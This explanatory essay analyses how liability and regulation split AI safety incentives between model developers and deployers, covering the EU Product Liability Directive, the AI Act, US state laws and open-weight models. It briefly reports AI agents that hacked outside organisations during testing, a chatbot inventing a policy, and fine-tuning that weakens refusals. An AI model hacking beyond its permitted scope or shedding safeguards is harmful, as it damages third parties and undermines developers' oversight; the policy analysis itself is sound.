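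The last row shows the biggest change for developers. A deployer's inability to pay damages used to hurt only the victim, but under the Directive it also hurts the developer. A developer with many small customers now has a reason to make its model safer for them, or to check whether they could pay damages before accepting them. If the deployer can pay, a well-drafted contract can shift the whole loss back to it, which again leaves the developer without that incentive.

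Holding both companies strictly liable doesn't solve two-sided moral hazard either, because Anna is paid only once and the companies' final shares of that payment still add up to 100%.

Someone also has to decide whether the developer was 70% or 40% responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for courts to map how the choices of developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users led to a harm. Courts would treat the safety measures built into an AI system as evidence of the care its makers took. In Anna's case, the map would connect the missed decimal point to both the model's training and the missing dose check. This would organise the evidence, but a judge would still have to decide the percentage.

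### Changes after the sale

A deployer may change a model before selling a product built on it. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer. The modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. If the start-up had trained the model further on its own collection of labels and made it worse at reading numbers, it might be liable for the model as well as the app.

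Further training won't always count as a substantial modification. In general, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee when it assessed the risks, and must create a new danger or increase an existing one. A developer that sells a service for customizing its models has plainly foreseen that customers will customize them. It may also have kept control of the model, because the customization happens on its servers with its consent.

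Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the developer replaced the model with a cheaper version that misread labels, it could not defend itself by showing that the original had read them correctly.

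### Harms outside the Directive

Under the Directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves. The hotel that lost bookings because a chatbot invented its cancellation policy therefore has no claim under the Directive. Mobley could not have used it against Workday, and a travel agency could not use it to recover refunds that its own chatbot had wrongly promised.

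Bad advice is also a doubtful case, because the Directive treats software, but not information, as a product. A newspaper column once told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot told Anna the wrong dose, its developer might argue that the software had worked and only the information was wrong. She could answer that the chatbot's software produced the error itself, whereas a newspaper prints what its writer wrote. The judge in Garcia's case faced much the same problem when she separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed.

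The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people sue over negligence involving AI, including for some harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with such claims must still rely on national law, which differs between member states and often requires evidence that only the company has.

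### Did the lawsuits make companies more careful?

Both chatbot companies added safeguards after families sued them. Futurism reports that Character.AI pointed to safety updates it had issued after news of Garcia's suit, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls about a month later.

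The order of events is weak evidence that the suits were the cause. OpenAI could hardly have planned its improvements in a few hours, so it had probably been working on some of them already. It may have known the suit was coming and published early. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and a company might want to fix that whether or not anyone sued.

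Character.AI's age limit came more than a year after Garcia sued, when the company also faced several other pressures. More families had sued. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they protected children from harm by companion chatbots. California's governor had signed a law on such chatbots in October. News coverage of the deaths could also have driven away parents and investors without any lawsuit, though the lawsuits produced much of that coverage. Government pressure has grown since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in a single week in October 2026.

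The better way to test whether lawsuits led these companies to add safeguards is to compare safeguards within one company. If OpenAI quickly fixed the failures described in the Raines' complaint but was slow to fix equally serious ones that no complaint mentioned, the lawsuit would be a likely reason. Internal emails and budgets might show this, and the coordinated cases could make some of them public. Comparing these companies with rivals that nobody sued would be a weaker test, because a rival may read the complaint and add the same safeguard to avoid being sued next. The two would then look alike even if the lawsuit had changed both.

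We would learn little about split incentives even from good evidence on these two companies, because each had trained the model and run the chatbot itself. To learn whether lawsuits work further upstream, we would need to know whether Google now requires more of the chatbot companies that buy its computing power, or whether Workday changed its software after Mobley sued. But Google's settlement is confidential and Workday's bias tests are privileged. The secrecy also limits what other suppliers can learn from these cases. A developer deciding whether to spend €2,000 on safety would want to know what such claims usually cost, but the only upstream claim among these cases that has ended was settled for an undisclosed sum.

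## The EU AI Act and US state laws

A court can make an AI company pay only after someone has been harmed, but under the European Union's AI Act and several American state laws, a regulator can punish a company for breaking its legal duties even if nobody was hurt. Whether such a law helps with split incentives depends largely on whether it binds both the developer and the deployer, and whether it lets the deployer find out how much safety work the developer has done.

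### Three companies and a hiring tool

Suppose a start-up rents a developer's language model and builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. In the AI Act's terms, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the start-up is the provider of an AI system, and only the supermarket is a deployer. (In the broader sense, the start-up is a deployer too, because it builds a product on another firm's model.)

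The Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, so the start-up has most of the duties. It must manage the tool's risks, check its data, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. It must also write instructions, which the supermarket has to follow. The supermarket must also assign trained staff to oversee the tool, watch for problems and tell applicants that it is using AI.

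The developer's duties don't depend on what the start-up builds. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the start-up had built a travel chatbot instead, it would have to do little beyond making clear to customers that they were talking to a machine.

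*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) analyses this division using the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The division is sensible by those standards, because only the developer can retrain the model, the start-up chose to use it for hiring, and the supermarket knows its own applicants. But the start-up can't test its tool properly without knowing what the developer did, and the supermarket knows only what the start-up tells it about the tool.

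### What the developer has to hand over

The developer must give the start-up enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. An annex to the Act lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and size, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on that list, but the developer must record them in separate documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request. The start-up could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without seeing the results, but the developer may withhold trade secrets.

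The Commission approved a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025. Developers that sign it fill in a standard form about each model, tell customers whom to ask for more information, and normally answer those requests within 14 days. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

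Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the code concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. A developer could do all of this well and still supply a model that gives lower scores to applicants who took time off to raise children. Developers send the full safety report to the AI Office, and the code requires them to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

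If the developer gives the start-up nothing useful, the start-up can complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complaining is cheaper than suing a supplier, and the Commission treats complaints confidentially. But it does not accept anonymous complaints, and a developer might guess who had complained if only one customer had been asking for the missing document. The supermarket can't use this channel because it is open only to companies that build on a model.

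### When a customer becomes the provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without having built the original system. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen with high-risk AI: the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the supermarket bought a general office assistant and set it to rank job applicants, the supermarket would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's seller would no longer be the provider of that particular system.

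The seller would still have to give the supermarket enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an account of the assistant's "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the terms of use is probably enough. The exemption seems fair to a seller that doesn't want its product used for hiring. But it also lets a seller keep the revenue from customers who ignore the restriction, as long as the seller doesn't look too closely at how they use the product.

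A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system, like the developer in the hiring example, must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its own duties. This could improve on ordinary supply contracts, which promise very little about quality. But the Act leaves the details to the two companies, and the start-up has much less bargaining power. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies don't have to use them.

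### The one-third threshold

A customer that trains a model further may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties under Article 53. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. In this example, a customer becomes a provider if its own training takes more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

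| Further training by the customer | Operations | Share of the original | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens (about 100,000 job applications) | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/150,000 | $80 |
| 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 1/150 | $80,000 |
| 5 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1/3 | $4 million |

The costs assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The start-up would have to do 50,000 times as much training as in the first row to reach the threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects customers to become model providers only in exceptional cases. Even then, they have to document only their own changes.

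These figures apply if the customer knows or can estimate how much computing power the developer used. Otherwise, the guidelines substitute one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The model in the example is just below the systemic-risk line, so the substitute threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²². The customer in the second row would then become a provider, although it had added less than 1% to the original training. Developers often keep their computing power secret, and here that secrecy would give the customer extra duties without disadvantaging the developer.

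Computing power is also a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's safety. A customer could spend $4 million teaching a model Finnish without making it any more dangerous. Laufer and colleagues note that much cheaper training can weaken a model's refusals. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes a test that combines computing power with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This would catch more of the changes that matter, but a small company would find it harder to tell whether its change met the test than to compare two computing figures, provided it had both.

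Hacker and Holweg also suggest a way to work out who caused a fault. The developer keeps a copy of the original model and tests it in general conditions, and the customer tests the modified version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified model gives a harmful answer and the original doesn't, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customer. This would often be right, but harmless extra training on job applications, for example, could make a model stop refusing illegal requests. The original would pass the test, even though the developer could perhaps have made its safety training harder to undo.

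A customer below the threshold still has to test its product if the product is high-risk. For the start-up, that means testing the whole hiring tool, including the effects of its own training. A travel agency that trains its chatbot further doesn't have to do this, because the chatbot isn't high-risk, and the developer doesn't have to document the agency's changes either.

### What changed in July 2026

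The duties on developers took effect in August 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems were due a year later, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU postponed the rules because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, as were the national bodies that were supposed to check compliance.

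For 16 months after the original date, the developer has to give the start-up information about the model, but the Act does not yet require the start-up to manage the hiring tool's risks or the supermarket to supervise it. Other laws still apply, including those against discrimination. The Act's arrangement during this period is the reverse of the one that backfires in Laufer's game, where the rule binds only the deployer. Article 53 isn't quite a safety floor for the developer either, since it mostly requires documents.

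The same amendment made the information duties more specific by listing the documentation, information on failure modes and testing access that an original seller owes a new provider. It also named AI models among the things that need a written supply agreement. These provisions concern high-risk systems, so the start-up will have to wait for them too. It could ask for the same terms now, but the developer has little reason to agree before the law requires it.

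The amendment also introduced one rule that directly concerns whether safeguards work. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against this. Safeguards can range from cleaning the training data to filtering the output, but they must demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the images.

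This makes each company responsible for something it controls, and it protects people who have no contract with either of them. If a start-up builds an image app on another company's model, it can rely on the developer's safety training or add its own filter, but it must check that the result is good enough. That requirement gives the start-up a reason to ask the developer hard questions, but it won't have the same reason to ask about harms that no rule covers.

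### What the AI Office has enforced

The AI Office gained its powers over developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and will use these powers where dialogue is not enough.

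The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

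In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission had by late November asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The only publicly reported steps by then were requests for information, not fines or withdrawals.

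There had been little enforcement, but the powers were less than four months old. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares them with the EU's rules for large online platforms. The first proceedings under those rules produced no fines in the first year, yet platforms took the rules more seriously once the Commission started asking questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

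The hacking incidents involved developers' own agents, so the investigation won't show whether customers are getting the information they need. Complaints from start-ups would be better evidence, but the Commission keeps them confidential. It could publish the number of complaints without naming anyone.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessments of those risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives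 companies 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

Neither the California law nor the New York law imposes duties on deployers. Both make some upstream safety work visible, because anyone can read what developers publish and, under California's law, a developer that lies can be fined up to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, however, that is 0.005% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

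The information also covers only extreme harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The start-up would learn something about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but nothing about whether it ranks applicants fairly. It has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model that can't help build such a weapon, because the people at risk are third parties. Publication could still help by alerting legislators or embarrassing a careless developer.

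### Colorado's first law

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that bound both sides of the hiring example. It covered AI that made or substantially influenced important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. (Colorado's "developer" includes the start-up that sells the hiring tool.)

The supermarket had to assess the tool's impact every year, and the start-up had to give it the information to do so. That information included how the start-up had tested for discrimination by the tool and what it had done to reduce it. Of the laws described here, this one came closest to letting the deployer see the supplier's actual effort.

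The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 after strong criticism from industry. xAI then sued to block it, and in April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that this was the first time the federal government had asked a court to strike down a state AI law. Three days later, a judge suspended enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1.

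Supporters of the first law wanted to protect people from decisions they could not see or challenge. Its critics thought the duties would be expensive, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in the state. The Justice Department argued that provisions meant to promote diversity were unconstitutional because they treated people differently based on personal characteristics.

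The critics had a point about cost, since every employer that used a tool would have had to assess it separately. But as with Workday's software, the seller could run most of the tests once for all its customers, so the cost was a better reason to shift work to the seller than to reduce testing overall.

### Colorado's second law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from January 2027, removes the Colorado AI Act's requirements that companies assess their tools' impact and take reasonable care. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

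The start-up must tell the supermarket what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known risks and limitations are, and how people should supervise it. It doesn't have to describe its tests. It must notify the supermarket when an update is likely to change the tool's results, which would help with the faulty updates that supply contracts leave customers to pay for. If it withholds information that the supermarket needs for its own notices, it must say so.

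The supermarket must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the tool's part in the decision. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

Colorado's new law does more to allocate liability between developers and deployers. Both can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, which settles for Colorado the question of developer liability that Workday has been litigating in California. Courts divide damages according to each company's fault, and a contract between the companies cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination.

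Suppose a lawsuit over the hiring tool would lead to $2 million in damages, and the start-up could cut the yearly chance of such a lawsuit from 20% to 10% by spending $80,000 on better testing. The testing would prevent $200,000 of expected damages, so it is worth doing. If a court would assign 60% of the fault to the start-up, testing would save the start-up $120,000, so it would test. If its share were 30%, testing would save it only $60,000, which is less than the testing costs, so it would not. The incentive may be stronger than in this example, because a court would probably assign less fault to a company that had tested carefully.

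The start-up is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. If the supermarket uses the tool in some other way, the start-up can also ask the supermarket to cover its losses, but only if the start-up had handed over the required documents. This gives the start-up a financial reason to write them.

Colorado's law binds the seller and the user of a hiring tool, but often not the company that trained the underlying foundation model. That company counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the model for use in decisions such as hiring, but not if someone built the model into a hiring tool without the company's "actual knowledge". A model developer that never asks what its customers are building is therefore less likely to be covered than one that monitors them.

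Enforcement may be light. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). A rejected applicant can't sue over a missing notice, but can still sue over discrimination. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the financial year in which the law takes effect, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, enough to fund two fifths of one employee's position.

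### Which laws show the deployer anything?

| Law | Whom it binds | What a customer can learn about upstream safety work | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, all general-purpose models | Developer | Capabilities and limitations, but not necessarily test results | August 2025 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer | At most a public summary of the safety report | August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | System provider and deployer, with a written agreement for suppliers | Whatever the written agreement provides | December 2027 or August 2028 |
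| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | A published safety framework | January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 | Seller and user of the tool | How the seller tested for discrimination | Never |
| Colorado, 2026 | Seller and user of the tool | Known risks and limitations, and important updates | January 2027 |

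*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules for general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the danger depends on what people use the model for. Article 53 of the AI Act fits that description quite well. The paper recommends regulating uses instead, but a rule about hiring tools applies first to companies that can't see how the developer trained the model. Wang and colleagues recognise this, and recommend that regulators look at everyone who contributes to the risk of a particular use. The AI Act's written agreements are a modest step in that direction.

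Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that more disclosure would not settle who is responsible. An agent that emails the wrong applicants may have failed because of the model, the start-up's software or the supermarket's settings. Even if all three companies had excellent documents, each could still expect another to prevent the mistake. Colorado's rule on dividing fault deals with this, but only for discrimination.

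### Documents and safety

Documents that meet the legal requirements may be of little use. A start-up could warn that its hiring tool "may rank some applicants unfairly", or report that in a test on 5,000 applications, the tool ranked people with a career break 12 places lower than equally qualified people without one. Both statements describe known limitations, but the supermarket could use only the second to work out what to check or how much more a better tool would be worth.

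Requiring companies to disclose only known limitations also penalises those that look for them. If one seller spends $50,000 on tests and finds three faults, it must list all three, while a rival that runs no tests can honestly list none. A customer comparing the two documents might choose the worse tool. Colorado's first law avoided this by also requiring sellers to describe their tests, so customers could have seen when a seller that listed no faults had run no tests.

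There is little direct evidence about the documents customers receive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford, measures what developers disclose publicly. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models after release.

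The average fell even though the AI Act's duties on developers had started four months earlier, but this doesn't show that the Act failed. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, that they had not scored before. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone. The Act also lets developers send much of this information to customers privately, and the index would not count it. Still, small companies and the public can't easily compare models using documents that developers share only on request.

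Someone could test the private documents by asking each developer, as an ordinary small customer would, for the information that the Code of Practice promises. The test would record how many developers replied within 14 days and whether a start-up could use their answers to predict where its product would fail.

It would be harder to find out whether the laws make products safer. Comparing hiring tools in Colorado with those in neighbouring states might show no difference even if the law worked, because a seller that improves its tool for Colorado will probably sell the same version everywhere. It would be better to compare sellers that have customers in Colorado with sellers that don't, by running the same test applications through their tools before and after January 2027. From January 2028, the attorney general must also report separately how many cases the state has brought against developers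 and against deployers. Those figures will show where the state is enforcing the law, but a low number could mean either that companies are complying or that the state can't bring many cases with only two fifths of an employee.

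## Open-weight models: developers without a contract with deployers

A developer that sells access to a model can monitor how customers use it, change the terms of use and cut customers off. It loses most of that power if it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer may earn nothing when someone uses the model, can't see what they use it for, and can't take it back. A deployer can modify its copy, including the safeguards the developer trained into it.

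If the travel agency downloads a model instead of renting one, the developer may never learn that the agency exists. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but the agency has to notice and install it.

### What a licence asks for

The developer can still set conditions in a licence. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model free of charge, with two conditions for large companies. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company's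 internal use.

Both conditions protect Moonshot's income or its name. The licence's only safety requirement is that users obey the law. Moonshot supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability, whereas ordinary supply contracts usually let a customer recover up to a year's fees. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the earlier Kimi K2 licence added only the naming condition to a standard open-source licence. Moonshot has since tightened its terms to secure payment rather than to make deployers more careful.

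A developer could put safety conditions in a licence, but it would struggle to enforce them. Anyone can see that a product doesn't display the name "Kimi K3", but outsiders can't see that a deployer has removed a required filter from its own servers. The developer also can't cut off the deployer's access to the model, so it would have to find out about the breach and sue. Safety conditions would work better for the large companies that need a separate agreement with Moonshot, because Moonshot knows who they are and they have money to lose.

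### Who pays for safety in a free model

Suppose 10,000 deployers use the same model, and extra safety training would cost $1 million and save each of them $500, or $5 million in total. If they all rent the model from its developer, and the developer can raise its fees by half of what they save, it earns an extra $2.5 million in fees, so it does the training.

If the developer publishes the weights and only 1,000 of the deployers still pay to use the model on its servers, it can recover at most $250,000. It will probably recover less, because rival hosts can run the same weights with the same safety training, and customers can leave if the developer charges more. When Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through the OpenRouter marketplace, and most charged the same price as Moonshot, according to Willison.

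A developer of open-weight models has more reason to pay for precautions that stay on its own servers, such as a filter, than for precautions built into the weights, because rival hosts get only the weights. But a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on people who run the model elsewhere.

The developer may also gain a better reputation. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) describes a developer that gives up more revenue, but gains more in reputation, the more open it makes its model. Suppose a deployer's product earns 100, the developer of a closed model would get 40% of that, and the reputation from a fully open model is worth 10% of it. The developer then gets 40 if it keeps the model closed, 25 if it makes it half open and 10 if it makes it fully open. Openness can still be more profitable because the deployer takes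 over the cost of running the model. In general, the developer prefers to keep a strong model closed, since it can sell access without anyone improving it. The paper covers performance, not safety. Developers could gain reputation from safety too, but only if outsiders can tell how safe a model is.

### How openness changes what deployers invest

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how openness affects the work a deployer does to adapt a model for its users. It defines openness to include documentation and tools as well as weights. In the paper's economic model, the deployer has one supplier in the first period, and a rival developer appears in the second.

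If the developer's fee stays the same, openness leads the deployer to invest more because it makes adaptation cheaper. The deployer does (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c units of work, where η is openness, θ is the deployer's revenue per unit of use, w is the fee and c scales the cost of adaptation. With θ = 5, w = 2.5 and c = 1, increasing openness from 0 to 1.5 raises the deployer's work from 1.25 units to about 3.1.

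But the developer chooses its fee and its openness together. The tools it publishes also make the rival's model easier to adopt. The deployer's experience works in the opposite direction, because it makes the original model cheaper to keep. The developer's best strategy depends on the strength of this learning effect, k. The table uses the values from one of the paper's illustrations, with a choice of two fees and a maximum openness of 1.5:

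| Learning effect, k | Developer's strategy | Fee | Openness | Deployer's work, period 1 | Deployer's work, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Earn what it can, then lose the deployer | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.20 | Restrict openness to keep the deployer | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.26 | Cut the fee to keep the deployer | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 |

A law requiring full openness would change nothing in the first row. In the second row, it would nearly double the deployer's work in both periods. In the third row, the developer could no longer keep the deployer, so it would have no reason to charge a low fee. It would raise the fee to 2.5, and the deployer's work would fall from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rise only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. The total gain to firms and users would fall by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, and find that it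 can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the rival's model.

These results are about adapting a model, which may or may not make it safer. A travel agency might use an open model's tools to stop the model from inventing refund policies but do nothing about harm to strangers. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the original model fixed, so their results don't show whether openness leads the developer to spend less on safety.

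### Should the law bind everyone who modifies a model?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what governments should do about companies and individuals that modify someone else's model. It argues that modification can add risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, sometimes by accident. It cites research in which further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the techniques in that research improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

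A rule that binds only the original developer can fail to cover the modified version that people use. Most cheap changes also fall far below the one-third threshold at which the EU treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, though it is often hard to tell whether a harmful model had been modified.

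They don't want to regulate everyone who modifies a model, because too many people do. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Suppose 1,000 firms modify one model, ten of them make it more dangerous, and a safety assessment costs $20,000. Assessing every version would cost $20 million, or $2 million for each dangerous one. A large company could afford its assessment, but a start-up might give up or ignore the law. Small firms may also know too little about the original model to assess it well.

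Williams and colleagues prefer to begin with voluntary guidance for both sides. They think governments that regulate the original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. If modified models still cause enough harm, governments could regulate firms that modify a regulated model and either knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have other reasons to believe they have created an unacceptable risk. These firms would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

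This would be much cheaper. If a $500 check picked out 50 of the 1,000 firms for a full assessment, the total cost would be $1.5 million instead of $20 million. But the check might miss some of the ten dangerous versions, and a firm that never tests its changes has less reason to believe they are dangerous.

Rules for the original developer have drawbacks too, as Williams and colleagues recognise. To protect itself, a developer might ban useful modifications or spy on its customers. It might also set up a subsidiary to do the training the rules forbid it to do. The regulator would have no direct power over a deployer that removed a safeguard.

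Open-weight models are the biggest difficulty for Williams and colleagues' proposal. A developer can check customers' identities, monitor them and limit modifications only while it controls access to the model. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the duties they suggest would be impractical once anyone can download the model. Registration wouldn't help much against criminals either, since they would not register. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to take most of its precautions before release.

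### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI took one such precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training. The weights were available by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced this to security-related material in the training data and to security tasks among the exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, alongside a version trained without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its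 hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's results for K3 and a rival open model:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only a sixth of the increase in hacking ability since K3, so the released model is still far more capable than its predecessor. The precaution remains in place after release because it is part of the weights, whereas a filter on Moonshot's servers would apply only to people who use those servers. The test doesn't show how much of the lost ability further training could restore.

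Moonshot paid to find and remove the data and to train a version for comparison. Companies that use AI to test their own defences may also be worse off, since the released model is less skilled at finding ways in. The benefit went to people whose computers an attacker might otherwise have broken into, most of whom have no dealings with Moonshot. This benefit is an externality, so deployers' payments can't explain why Moonshot acted.

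The gain from the removal depends on other developers' models, because an attacker can choose the best one available. According to Moonshot's figures, its model would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's if Moonshot had not made the removal, and is now slightly worse. The removal therefore kept the best score among these open models at 85.7% rather than 90.5%. If another developer releases an open model that scores 95%, the removal will protect hardly anyone.

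### Why would Moonshot do this?

According to Maier, Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and it thought such abilities should spread gradually. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams that check old code for flaws.

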